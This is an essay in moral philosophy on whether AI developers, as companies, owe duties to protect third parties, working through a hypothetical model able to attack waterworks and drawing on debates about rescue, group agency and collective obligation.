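# Do AI developers, as institutions, have duties to protect third parties?

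## Duties to strangers and who might owe them

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, not the people who work for it or the many firms that only use its models. Much of what it owes others is fairly easy to trace to its contracts with customers and staff, its terms of service with users, and the laws of the countries where it operates. In moral philosophy and business ethics, philosophers disagree about whether it also owes anything to people outside these ties.

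Suppose a developer discovers in testing that its new model can break into the control software of town waterworks. It could warn the towns, which are not its customers, or hold the model back until they have repaired the flaw. Either step would take some time and money, and no law requires either. The people who drink the water are third parties, meaning that what the developer does or fails to do affects them, but they have no contract, employment or other prior tie with it. Does anyone on the developer's side owe them protection, and if so, is it the company itself or only the people who run it?

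### Harming, protecting and aiding

As Lichtenberg observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, nobody seriously disputes that people have duties not to harm others, which philosophers call negative duties. Positive duties, which require someone to give aid, are far more contested, partly because it is hard to say where they would stop. There is always more suffering to relieve, and a duty to relieve it could take up a person's whole life. This is the worry of overdemandingness, that a supposed duty may require so much of a person that it cannot be a real duty.

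Many philosophers also think that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn held that the right against being harmed is harder to override than the right to be helped. On that view, a company would need a much stronger justification for contaminating a water supply than for failing to stop someone else from doing so. But Collins, in *Duties and Poverty*, points out that refraining from harm can also mean giving up a great deal. A developer that shelves a profitable model because it is dangerous, for example, gives up substantial profits.

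Duties also differ in whom we owe them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts natural (or general) duties, which everyone owes to everyone, with special obligations, which come from a relationship or a past act, such as a friendship or a promise. Its example of a general duty is close to the case of the waterworks. You are sitting in a bar and know that somebody has poisoned the drink of the person beside you. You would owe a warning to anyone in that seat, and anyone in your seat would owe it too, so the duty is general even though only one person needs the warning and perhaps only you can give it. Your knowledge and closeness put you in a position to carry out the duty, but you owe it simply because the drinker is a person.

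The absence of a contract therefore rules out only the duties that come from contracts. General duties remain, and a company could also have a duty that arises from something it did. Collins gives the case of a driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of her own and still owes the pedestrian redress because she contributed to the injury. If Collins is right, a developer that builds a dangerous model may owe strangers something that an uninvolved company does not.

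Dividing duties into not harming and aiding leaves a gap for cases where the threat comes from somebody else. The American philosopher Henry Shue addressed it in *Basic Rights* (1980), arguing that every basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people of what the right guarantees, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those whom others have already deprived. The Norwegian human rights scholar Asbjørn Eide set out a similar scheme in a 1987 United Nations report on the right to food. In his terms, respecting a right means not violating it, protecting it means taking the measures needed to stop other individuals or groups from violating it, and fulfilling it means making sure that people can obtain what they cannot secure by their own efforts. A UN committee took up the scheme in 1999, and Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, describes "respect,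 protect, and fulfil" as almost a mantra of human rights institutions.

For the developer in the example, respecting the townspeople's rights means not attacking the waterworks. Protecting them means warning the towns, or keeping the model away from people who would attack. Fulfilling their rights might mean supplying clean water if the system failed, which few people would expect of a software company. The serious disagreement is over protection. From here on, a duty to protect means a duty to prevent other people, or events, from harming someone. It is not always easy to distinguish from the duty not to harm. If the company releases the model and a criminal uses it to attack a waterworks, one might say that the company failed to protect the town, or that it contributed to the harm.

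Eide wrote for states, and his scheme cannot simply be carried over to companies. His 1987 report did add that all members of society share a responsibility for realising human rights, and his update for the United Nations (1999) said that non-state actors "also have responsibilities" and called for a code of conduct for business. But he worked out the content of the state's obligations in some detail and gave the companies' share only a few lines. (Eide also used "third parties" for those who do the threatening, such as sellers of hazardous products. Here the term means the people under threat.)

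### The drowning child

Most modern discussion of duties to strangers goes back to an example in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Aid from all sources stood at about £65 million, but keeping them alive for a year would take an estimated £464 million. He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argued that he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will muddy his clothes, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death.

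Singer drew a general principle from this and gave two versions of it. Under the stronger version, we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weaker version, which he thought sufficient for his argument, covers only very bad things that we can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant. A company following the stronger version would have to keep spending until its own losses were about as bad as the harm it was preventing. Under the weaker version, it could stop as soon as it would have to give up anything morally significant, though Singer does not say in general what counts as significant.

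Singer also denied that distance makes any moral difference. Distance once made it harder to know what people needed and to get help to them, but by 1971 relief organisations had largely removed that obstacle. He also did not think that the presence of other possible helpers reduces the duty. A passer-by who sees other people standing idle while a child drowns in a pond is no less obliged to save the child. Singer considered the reply that if everybody in his position gave £5 there would be enough for all the refugees, so he need give only £5. That would follow if everybody were in fact going to give £5, but they were not, so he could prevent more suffering by giving more. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that excuses itself by pointing to rivals who have done nothing.

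If Singer is right, it would be wrong for a company not to warn the towns, so warning them is a duty rather than an act of generosity. People still dispute that conclusion more than fifty years later. The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026) reports that people ask Singer about the pond so often that he compares it to fans demanding the same Rolling Stones song at every concert.

Nearly everyone agrees with Singer that the passer-by must save the drowning child, but many doubt the principle he draws from the case. The Oxford political theorist David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, agrees that we have a duty to save a person from death or serious harm when we can do so with fairly little sacrifice, and that we owe it to foreigners as much as to fellow citizens. But he imagines a passer-by hurrying to catch a weekly plane to a famine, where a relief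 operation will stall without him. Miller thinks he must save the child even if he misses the plane and more people die as a result. If so, the duty of rescue cannot be just one application of a general duty to prevent as much harm as possible. Miller bases it on the direct encounter between two people, one of whom depends entirely on the other at that moment, and he concludes that Singer cannot extend it to global poverty.

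This argument rests heavily on intuition, as Miller admits, and a convinced follower of Singer will say that the man should catch his plane. It is also unclear which side of Miller's line an AI developer falls on. The company does not meet the townspeople face to face, but Miller allows that a drone operator who sees someone in peril through a remote camera, and who has the only drone in the area, may have a duty to rescue them. A developer that alone knows of a flaw in the waterworks is more like that operator than like one donor among millions.

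The law gives only limited guidance. Only some states have "Bad Samaritan" laws, which punish people who fail to make an easy rescue. In a 1970 case that Miller cites, the British judge Lord Reid denied that happening to be near a stranger in danger could create a legal duty, but conceded that there might be "a moral duty".

Singer's principle applies only to harm that we have the power to prevent. This condition rests on the old maxim "ought implies can", which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A passer-by who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning man, though he may have a duty to shout for help. Collins uses a more specific version, that "duty" implies "ability", and also assumes that only agents can have duties. "Humanity" and "the international community" cannot decide or do anything, so saying that they must act gives the task to nobody.

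According to the maxim "ought implies can", an agent has a duty to do something only if it can do it. The maxim doesn't settle whether being able to help is ever enough to create a duty to help. Collins thinks it is when someone's situation is dire, while Miller also requires some link between the rescuer and the victim.

### Blame and what should now be done

Suppose that criminals have used the model against one town's waterworks. People will ask whether the developer was at fault and who should now warn the other towns. The first question is about blame, which depends on who caused a harm and whether they acted wrongly. Much of the philosophical writing on the responsibility of groups concerns blame in this sense. The second question is about forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should act next. Someone can have this responsibility without being to blame. The passer-by must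 wade into the pond to save the child, even though he did not push the child in and nobody blames him for the child's being there.

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about responsibility for sweatshops, where poor conditions result from the choices of many buyers, suppliers and governments. If responsibility means only liability, each of them can cite ignorance, orders or competitive pressure as an excuse. Young proposed that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, in proportion to their position and power, whether or not they are to blame for the result.

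Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Young's work to AI and distinguishes three senses of "responsible". The first is authorship, where an act is attributable to someone, who is liable for it. For example, a developer who overlooks the risk that a system will discriminate against black people must answer for the damage. The second is a duty of care for some task, such as a start-up's obligation to comply with European data protection and AI law. The third is an obligation to justify oneself by giving reasons that the people affected can understand. Buddeberg finds that the debate about AI concentrates on authorship and, to some extent, on justification, which implies that it neglects the duty of care. That duty matters most for the waterworks, because the towns need someone to act before there is any damage to attribute.

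However, her example of a duty of care is compliance with the law, which is little help where no law applies. She mainly proposes that we all share a responsibility to examine, in public debate, how companies develop AI and whether the rules for it are just. This is valuable because it gives strangers standing to demand reasons from a developer. But if everyone shares the responsibility, the towns still don't know who should warn them.

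### Who might hold the duty

AI systems are not serious candidates to owe these duties for now. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers think such systems lack the freedom and the capacity to act for reasons that responsibility requires. The remaining candidates are individuals, states and organisations.

Nobody disputes that individuals are moral agents, but hardly any engineer or manager could hold back a model alone, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. States have the authority to protect people and, on many accounts, the primary duty to do so, but Collins notes that some are unable or unwilling to. An organisation such as an AI developer may have both the knowledge and the means, but some sceptics deny that it can have moral duties of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes one of them, R. S. Downie, who holds that only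 individuals make moral choices, so a company, as distinct from its members, has no moral responsibility.

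## What makes a company able to hold a moral duty

Other philosophers share Downie's view that a company cannot make moral choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doubt to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that groups cannot think or form intentions as groups, and to the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous". Opponents of this view argue that some organisations have procedures that do roughly what deliberation does for a person, and that an organisation with the right kind of procedure can have duties of its own.

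### French on corporate decisions

The philosopher Peter French gave an influential version of this argument in 1979. He held that companies have a "corporate internal decision structure", made up of an organisation chart, which fixes who may decide what, and rules for telling when a decision counts as the company's own. Suppose an engineer at the developer puts a new model online because the release committee has approved it under the company's rules. On French's account, the company has released the model. If the same engineer leaks the model out of spite, the company has not released it, even though the engineer typed the same commands.

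According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French holds that organisations of this kind can choose a course of action on rational grounds, hold their members to stricter standards of conduct than people face elsewhere, and give people powers that go with defined roles. A group of bystanders on a beach has none of these features, so French would not treat it as a moral agent.

French also pointed out that some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "lost the football game", can be true only of groups. This does little to establish moral agency, because only a line of cars can form a traffic jam, and traffic jams have no duties. The decision structure is a better argument, but a sceptic can accept all of it and still say that the people on the committee made the decision and the company's rules merely labelled it the company's. Answering the sceptic would require showing that a company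 can reach a view that is not simply its members' view.

### The case for group agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent. They count something as an agent, whatever it is made of, if it represents how things are, has motivations to act, and can process both and act on them. On this account, a company can "believe" that its model could break into a waterworks without having any experience of believing it, if the finding plays the role of a belief in what the company does. For example, the security team plans around the finding, and the release committee treats it as settled.

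The argument that some groups really are agents in this sense has two premises. The first is that we cannot adequately explain what some organisations do without ascribing beliefs and aims to them. List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that good method in social science often requires this. For example, an economist predicting how a developer will respond to a rival's new model will ask what the company is aiming at and how good it thinks the rival's model is. The economist cannot reconstruct every conversation among the staff, and the prediction might hold even if half of them left. The second premise is that if our best explanations of the world need something, we have good reason to think it is real. Scientists accept electrons on much the same grounds. Together the premises support realism about group agency, though List adds that it has "individualistic" foundations, so he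 and Pettit are not positing any substance beyond the members.

The claim that we cannot do without such explanations is the more doubtful of the two. People also say that a thermostat wants to keep the room warm, but an engineer can describe the thermostat without mentioning wants. A sceptic will say that talk of a company's beliefs is a similar shorthand, which a patient enough observer could replace with facts about the staff. List and Pettit's answer draws on a problem about voting.

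### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts with several judges, and Pettit generalised it under the name "discursive dilemma". Suppose the developer's board has three directors. The company's policy is to hold a model back if both of these are true: the model could help an attacker break into a waterworks, and the company's safeguards would fail to stop that attacker. Otherwise, it releases the model. The directors' views are as follows.

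| | The model could help an attacker | The safeguards would fail | Hold the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks that the model could help an attacker but that the safeguards are good enough. Carla thinks that the safeguards would fail but that the model could not help an attacker anyway. Both therefore favour release. The board votes two to one that the model could help an attacker, two to one that the safeguards would fail, and two to one against holding the model back. Although each director's views are consistent, these three majority decisions together contradict the board's own policy.

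If the board votes only on the conclusion, it will release the model but would struggle to justify the release to the towns. It could tell them that the model is harmless or that the safeguards will work, but two of the three directors reject each of these claims. If the board instead votes on the two findings and applies its policy to the results, the company will hold the model back, although most of its directors would release it.

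If the policy requires three findings instead of two before the company holds a model back, the company can make a decision that every director thinks is a mistake. Suppose each of the three directors rejects a different finding. Every finding still passes by two votes to one, so the company holds the model back, even though no director accepts all three findings.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure for judging connected questions like these can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows members any consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, based only on members' views on that question. A company that wants a consistent position has to give up one of these conditions, for example by letting its earlier judgements settle later ones. A board might adopt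 its policy in January, accept the two findings in March and May, and discover in June that it has committed itself to a decision that most directors would not make.

It clearly follows that we cannot learn a company's position just by asking what most of its directors think. It is less clear whether anything more follows. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's reasoning is invalid. A group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, but this does not show that facts about the group cannot be reduced to, or predicted from, facts about its members. The table seems to support this, since anyone who knows the policy, the voting rule and the six votes on the findings can work out what the company will do.

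So the dilemma supports a weaker conclusion than List and Pettit hoped. But a duty-holder may not have to be irreducible. Even if a person's beliefs turn out to be reducible to facts about neurons, we would still expect that person to keep promises.

### Which groups qualify

Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, assumes that something like this picture is right and specifies more exactly which groups it fits. In her sense, a collective consists of agents united under a "rationally operated" group-level decision procedure. Each member must have some commitment, perhaps tacit, to abide by its results. The procedure depends on what members do, such as voting, giving orders or following them, but it must differ from the way any one of them makes personal decisions. Carrying out at least some of the group's decisions must also require members to act in ways that count as the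 group's actions.

She calls a group "rationally operated" when its members aim to keep its decisions in line with its current information and past decisions. When these conflict, the group has to work out which past decisions to keep, revise or drop. If its decision-making procedure can also process moral reasons, the group can have moral duties.

Since 2023 several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what safeguards they will require if they find those abilities. Suppose the developer in the waterworks example has such a framework. A test team reports on what the model can do, a safety committee reviews the report, and the chief executive decides whether to release the model.

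Most of the staff will carry out that decision even if they would have decided otherwise, which is the kind of commitment Collins has in mind. The process also combines the work of people with different expertise in a way that none of them would use alone. The chief executive may have the final say, but Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, allow that even a dictatorial rule can be a distinct group procedure. This is plausible if the chief executive works from the test results and the company's earlier commitments, but less so for a company whose founder ignores both, which looks more like one person's tool.

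A published framework matters most for whether the company operates its procedure rationally. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) holds that a group agent needs an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice" to be able to make and honour commitments. A framework issued in the company's name is such a commitment. The company can still meet Collins's condition if it rewrites the framework after working out why the old thresholds were wrong. If it releases a model that has failed its own tests and nobody there asks how the release fits with the results, that counts against its meeting the condition, although people also have lapses of this kind without ceasing to be agents.

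Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that such a procedure can process moral reasons, because people can recognise moral reasons that apply to others. A group's members can therefore recognise the reasons that apply to the group and design a procedure to take them into account. A framework under which likely deaths among strangers count against release seems to do this. A company could meet Collins's condition even if it counts those deaths only because it fears lawsuits. The condition requires only that the procedure be able to process moral reasons, and a committee that can weigh deaths as a legal risk can surely also weigh them as a moral reason.

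Without that emphasis on ability, a company could escape its duties by designing a procedure that ignores moral reasons. In *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues describe a similar puzzle raised by the philosopher Garrath Williams. If less capable agents are less responsible, a company with second-rate executives in a badly regulated market is less responsible for its misdeeds, which is strange. Collins partly avoids this problem by noting that decision procedures can be informal and can change over time. Even if the developer's framework doesn't mention warning outsiders, a director can raise the matter at the next meeting.

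### Whether a duty-holder needs an inner life

As far as anyone can tell, companies do not feel anything, and even some defenders of group agency accept this. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, uses integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, to argue tentatively that group agents have no conscious experience. Matthew Baddorf, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that only conscious things have minds, and that collectives, lacking consciousness, are therefore the wrong kind of thing to hold accountable.

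Vinit Haksar gives a more mixed answer in *Moral agents* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). By the standard he associates with Kant, a moral agent needs an inner life and an enduring self, so companies are at best "quasi-moral agents". He also considers a standard drawn from David Hume, under which we can praise or blame those whose conduct reflects their character. Groups, like people, can have lasting character traits, and Hume himself compared the self to a republic.

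Haksar thinks that different parts of our moral language call for different standards. It makes sense to say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries. But the IMF could not be sent to hell, and it makes no sense to say that it deserves to suffer there. Similarly, we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, without thinking that the child would deserve punishment after death.

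The weaker sense may be all we need for the waterworks. The townspeople want a warning whether or not the developer could deserve to suffer. But the comparison with the child is less reassuring, because we use moral language with small children partly to turn them into moral agents, and we do not rely on them to protect anybody.

Jon Garthoff's position, as Mansell and colleagues summarise it, is more helpful to someone who wants to hold companies to their duties. Garthoff separates having rights from having obligations. Anything that can feel pleasure and pain has moral standing, but only those who can think about reasons and regulate their actions accordingly have obligations. An infant therefore has rights but no obligations, while a company has obligations but no rights, because it has procedures for group deliberation but no feelings. If he is right, companies can have duties to us even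 though they feel nothing.

Kantians also disagree about whether a group can bear responsibility. Amy MacArthur argues that people can deliberate from a group standpoint and arrive at a principle of action that belongs to the group, which is then responsible for it. Tobey Scharding replies that on Kant's view responsibility is inalienable, so a company cannot take it over from its members.

### Whether the members are really in control

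Another doubt concerns autonomy. The philosopher Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2007 that it is unfair to hold collective agents responsible because they are too much under their members' control. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, support him with the familiar example of an evil neuroscientist who alters someone's brain so that the victim cannot help committing a crime. We excuse the victim, and they argue that a company is in much the same position, because it acts only through its members and has no meaningful way to reject what they put into it.

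But the neuroscientist is an outsider who overrides the victim's way of deciding. A company decides through directors and staff who follow its procedure, much as a person decides through a brain. The example fits better when someone subverts that procedure, as when a chief executive forges the test results.

List and Pettit hold that a company and an individual within it can both have control at once. On their view, the company's structure can make it likely that somebody will do something, while the individual who does it controls the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they never explain what a group's control would consist of. They argue only that it is no more mysterious in groups than in people. Kendy Hess has since proposed that collectives act freely when they act from their own "reasons-responsive mechanisms". By that test, the developer has control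 if evidence of a threat to the waterworks reliably changes what it does.

The philosopher Lars Moen argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) that this whole approach overlooks how the members of a group act strategically. From this, he concludes in *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) that members control how their group forms its attitudes and are therefore responsible for its behaviour.

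The three directors illustrate his point. If they vote honestly on the findings, the company will hold the model back, which Ben does not want. If Ben can guess how the others will vote, he can get his way by voting that the model could not help an attacker, although he believes it could. The finding that it could help an attacker then fails by two votes to one, and the company releases the model. Two of the three directors think the model is dangerous, but from outside the company appears to have judged it harmless.

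Ben is plainly responsible in this case, but the company may be too. He could change the outcome because he held a deciding vote and knew how his colleagues would vote, which is easier on a board of three than in a process that draws on dozens of engineers. Many people also report honestly out of professional habit, or because a colleague could later check what they wrote. Still, the more often members steer a company's conclusions in this way, the harder it is to say what a company duty would add to their own duties.

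### Whether blaming the company hides the people

Some objections to holding a company responsible are moral. Bhargava and Velasquez report Velasquez's worry that the individuals who brought about the harm may never face justice, while the punishment falls on cleaners, customers and shareholders who did nothing wrong. He also fears that if we think of a company as a person and its members as mere parts, we will be tempted to sacrifice the members' interests to the company's.

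Pettit worries about the opposite mistake, blaming only individuals. People in a large organisation are often blamelessly ignorant of how their work contributes to a harm, so blaming only individuals may leave a shortfall of responsibility, and people might set up companies to do things that nobody will answer for. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a bad outcome does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear, and that people who set up a company for a bad purpose are responsible for doing so. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that they should not, because attributing it to them achieves nothing we could not achieve in other ways and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

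Bhargava and Velasquez are right that some harms are nobody's fault. But most of this dispute is about blame and punishment after the event, and telling the developer to warn the towns doesn't punish its cleaners or shareholders. Velasquez's worry also has a forward-looking version: if "the company" must send the warning, every executive may assume that somebody else is sending it. But Collins thinks that a collective's duty plausibly entails a duty for at least one of its members, so the company's duty does not replace theirs.

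### Whether companies have the same duties as people

Someone could accept that companies have duties but think they have fewer than people do. Collins and Lawford-Smith take two examples from other philosophers. Singer asks a lot of individuals, but he does not think art galleries must give some of their proceeds to the poor, because their founders set them up for a different purpose and past donors might sue. John Broome holds that individuals' only duty about climate change is not to do harm, while governments have a duty to do good. If duties vary with the kind of agent, a company might have a duty to avoid harming strangers but no duty to help them.

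Against this, Collins and Lawford-Smith defend what they call parity, the claim that groups and individuals can have the same kinds of obligations with the same strength. They consider six kinds: keeping promises, not causing harm, giving up the benefits of injustice, favoring those closest to them, helping people in need, and remedying past harms. For each, they ask what an agent must be like to have the obligation and whether a group can be like that.

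The usual reasons for not causing harm, the victim's rights or the general good, do not depend on what sort of agent would cause it. An obligation to help requires that somebody is in need and that the agent can meet the need. Groups often can, and often have far more capacity to help than individuals do. A particular group may fail to meet one of these conditions, but so may a particular person, so being a group is not what rules out the obligation. If this argument is right, a company that knows a drink is poisoned owes the drinker a warning, just as the person on the next bar stool does.

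Founding purposes are a harder problem, because a developer might say that its investors paid for AI research and not for the protection of waterworks. Collins and Lawford-Smith concede that groups may more often than individuals be justified in putting their own ends before an obligation to help, but they deny that groups' obligations are inherently less demanding.

Collins argues in her article on collective agents that a company can never properly complain that a duty is overdemanding, and concludes that "we can ask an awful lot of collective agents". We protect individuals from extreme demands because they have their own lives and projects, and she finds that the main arguments for this protection have no counterpart for collectives. She discusses a small family-owned petrol station that might go under if it switched to sustainable energy. If the owners would suffer, we should weigh that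 as a harm to people. If the business cannot make the change, it has no duty to, because "ought implies can". In neither case is the duty too demanding for the business itself.

Her conclusion may be less severe in practice than it sounds, because the staff's jobs and the shareholders' savings still count as losses to people. It does rule out the reply that sending a warning would be too great a sacrifice for the developer itself. The parity argument, however, assumes that some groups are moral agents. It can persuade someone who thinks that a company's duties are narrow, but it gives Moen or a strict Kantian no reason to change their minds.

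In *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hess (2025) also treats what firms owe those around them, including active support, as essentially a question of moral responsibility.

### If a company's duty is only shorthand

If the sceptics are right that group agency is a fiction, a possibility Moen (2023) takes up in *Groups as fictional agents*, we could still say that the developer must warn the towns and mean only that its executives must see to it. Scharding recommends something like this for business ethics in general. She would break a company's action down into individual contributions and assess those, as she does for the bogus accounts scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. Rönnegard (2024), in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility*, argues instead that if corporate moral agency is a fallacy, then so are moral prescriptions for companies,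 and the study of corporate behaviour should move towards political philosophy and the rule of law.

In the simplest case, the shorthand changes very little. The chief executive knows about the flaw, can order a warning, and ought to do so.

Whether the company is itself an agent matters more when people leave. Suppose the developer promised the towns two years ago that it would tell them about any flaw it found, and all its directors have since been replaced. If the company is an agent, it made the promise and still has to keep it. The philosopher David Cooper observed that a collective can exist even as its membership changes. If the company's duty is only shorthand for the duties of its members, we need to explain why the new directors are bound by a promise they didn't make, perhaps by arguing that they took it on with the job. The same problem arises if their predecessors built a dangerous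 model.

The shorthand may also reduce how much strangers can demand. Executives have lives of their own and can object that a duty requires too much of them, but on Collins's view the company cannot. This difference matters less when the sacrifice is mainly financial, because executives who protect strangers with the company's money are not spending their own.

The views differ most clearly when no individual has done anything wrong. One team at the developer may know that the model can break into a certain kind of control software, while another knows which towns use that software. Each team reports honestly to its manager, nobody has reason to connect the two reports, and no warning goes out. If only individuals have duties, no one has failed a duty to the towns. A defender of group agency can say that the company failed them, because it had both reports and a procedure that could have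 brought them together.

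## Why individuals acting alone fall short

When the developer's two teams fail to connect their reports, each person knows too little to do better. Philosophers who want to move duties from individuals to institutions also argue that one person can do too little about most serious harms, and that doing enough about all of them would demand too much of a person. People often treat these arguments as one, but they have different premises and weak points.

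### Inability

Suppose the towns cannot repair their control software themselves, so a warning is not enough. The repair takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, and the towns need it within a month. One engineer can give at most 200 hours in that time. A partial repair protects nobody, since attackers will use any vulnerability that remains. An engineer who works alone all month therefore does 2 per cent of the work and prevents none of the harm. Fifty engineers who divide the work can finish it, provided they spend all their hours on the repair and none on coordination.

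The argument from inability runs as follows:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. No individual can repair the software alone.
3. So no individual has a duty to repair it.
4. The townspeople have a claim to protection, so somebody must have a duty to repair it.
5. So some organisation has that duty.

The first three steps are fairly safe, but they leave open whether an individual ought to do a share of the work, which depends on what other people do. Suppose that the repair needs fifty engineers and that sixty could help, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of turning up. On average forty-eight will come, and the chance of getting enough is only about 32 per cent. Yet each engineer also has about an 11 per cent chance of being the one whose hours complete the repair. That chance of protecting several towns may well be worth a month's work, so it is hasty to conclude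 that one person achieves nothing.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that people who share an obligation are not excused from their part just because they reasonably doubt that others will do theirs. They must be ready to act in case the others do. An engineer might do this by giving her name to anyone trying to organise the repair. An organisation could then ask who is free and replace those who drop out, which would raise the odds well above 32 per cent without anyone working longer hours.

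### Cost

Even when one person could deal with a threat, there may be too many threats for one person to deal with. Hence the argument from cost:

1. A supposed duty that would take over its holder's whole life is not a real duty.
2. Protecting everyone who needs protection would take over an individual's whole life.
3. So no individual has a duty to protect everyone who needs it.
4. An organisation can spread the work so that nobody has to give their life to it.
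5. So the duty should fall on organisations.

Small moral demands can add up to a large one. In *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, Tanyi repeats a story about someone deciding whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that can save a child from a painful illness. Giving the pound away clearly does more good, but a person who reasons this way about every spare pound will end up very poor.

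Singer would reject the first premise, but the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends something close to it. As Collins presents his view, each of us has a personal standpoint from which we plan and live our lives, and this standpoint matters in its own right. Scheffler therefore gives people a prerogative to count their own interests for more than an impartial observer would. If an engineer could give her own interests ten times the weight of other people's, for example, she could keep her free weekend unless giving it up would help others more than ten times as much as it would harm her.

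This protects people from having to make large sacrifices for small gains. It protects them much less when the gains are enormous, and protecting several towns is surely worth more than ten times as much as a month of one engineer's time. Berkey (2016) argues in *The demandingness of morality* that a principle can be moderate in its content and still demand a great deal in circumstances like ours. Defending a moderate principle therefore does not show that morality requires only moderate sacrifices.

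The reverse may hold for ordinary morality. Miller limits the duty of rescue mainly to people we encounter directly, partly because such encounters are rare and so the duty seldom demands much. But *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* proposes that we judge a moral theory by what it would demand in other possible worlds as well as in this one. In a world where we constantly came across drowning children, Miller's duty could take up most of the day.

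Liam Murphy thinks the real problem is unfairness. On his view, nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone did their part. Suppose the repair takes 10,000 hours and a hundred engineers could help, so a fair share is 100 hours each, and fifty refuse. The other fifty could still finish the job by giving 200 hours each, but Murphy's view allows them to stop at 100. That would leave the repair 5,000 hours short and the towns unprotected.

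That result is hard to accept, and Singer rejected the same reasoning about £5 donations. Miller's position in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* is more moderate. If Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and it is accidentally damaged, each owes half the repair, and Charles does not owe Ben's half if Ben refuses to pay. Miller thinks justice similarly requires each rescuer to do a fair share and no more. But when others do nothing, he thinks a rescuer who has done her share has a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do what they left undone.

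*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that people who fail to contribute treat the contributors unfairly if they are culpably indifferent to the need and leave work that others must take up. This seems true of the fifty who refuse. It does not follow that the willing engineers may pass the burden on to the towns, which have treated nobody unfairly.

Organisations can spread a burden among their members only if it can be divided. Fifty engineers can share 10,000 hours of work, but if someone has to enter a damaged pumping station, that person takes the whole physical risk, whoever employs them.

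### Knowledge and coordination

Someone with plenty of time and money to give may still not know whom to help, or whether others are already helping them. The argument from knowledge and coordination starts from this difficulty:

1. A duty can guide people only if they can find out what it requires of them.
2. What each person ought to do depends on who needs help and on what everybody else will do, and individuals usually cannot find this out.
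3. Institutions can gather the information and assign the tasks.
4. So institutions should have the duty to protect, and individuals should have the tasks that institutions assign to them.

Henry Shue made an argument of this kind in his 1988 article *Mediating Duties*. According to a 2021 summary, he began by distinguishing negative duties from positive ones. A person can respect everyone's negative rights at once by leaving them alone, but cannot feed or guard everyone. A universal right to such help therefore does not give each person a duty to help everyone else, and somebody has to divide up the work. People once divided it by geography because help could not travel far, but Shue thought that modern technology had removed that reason.

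He concluded that the work needs institutions, since scattered individual efforts make little difference. Suitable international institutions did not yet exist, so he proposed requiring existing ones, including transnational companies, to put part of their resources into positive duties. But he called them "institutional implementers" and thought philosophers first had to assign the underlying duties to individuals non-arbitrarily. If he is right, a company that protects strangers is carrying out a duty that individuals already have.

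In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) also derives special responsibilities from general ones. Everyone has a general duty to help people in danger, but if everyone on a crowded beach swims out to the same drowning man, they will get in one another's way. It works better to give the job to a lifeguard, though this makes sense only if the lifeguard can swim. On Goodin's view, such an assignment has no moral force of its own, and general considerations can override it. This suggests that if the lifeguard is asleep, the bathers cannot excuse themselves by saying that rescue is his job.

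Some dangers are predictable enough to assign responsibility for them in advance. Miller says that where people are likely to need rescuing, the duty should go to paid professionals. Garrett, in *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, criticizes writers on medical ethics for treating rescues as chance encounters between individuals instead of taking a wider social and institutional view. When a developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, finding one is hardly a chance encounter, so the developer can decide beforehand who will warn whom.

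### Institutional consequentialism

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting everyone's interests equally. The argument that acting alone demands too much of individuals applies most strongly to this view, because there is nearly always more good to be done. In response, András Miklós and Attila Tanyi (2017) argue in *Institutional Consequentialism and Global Governance* that institutions should pursue the best consequences, while individuals mainly have to set up and maintain those institutions.

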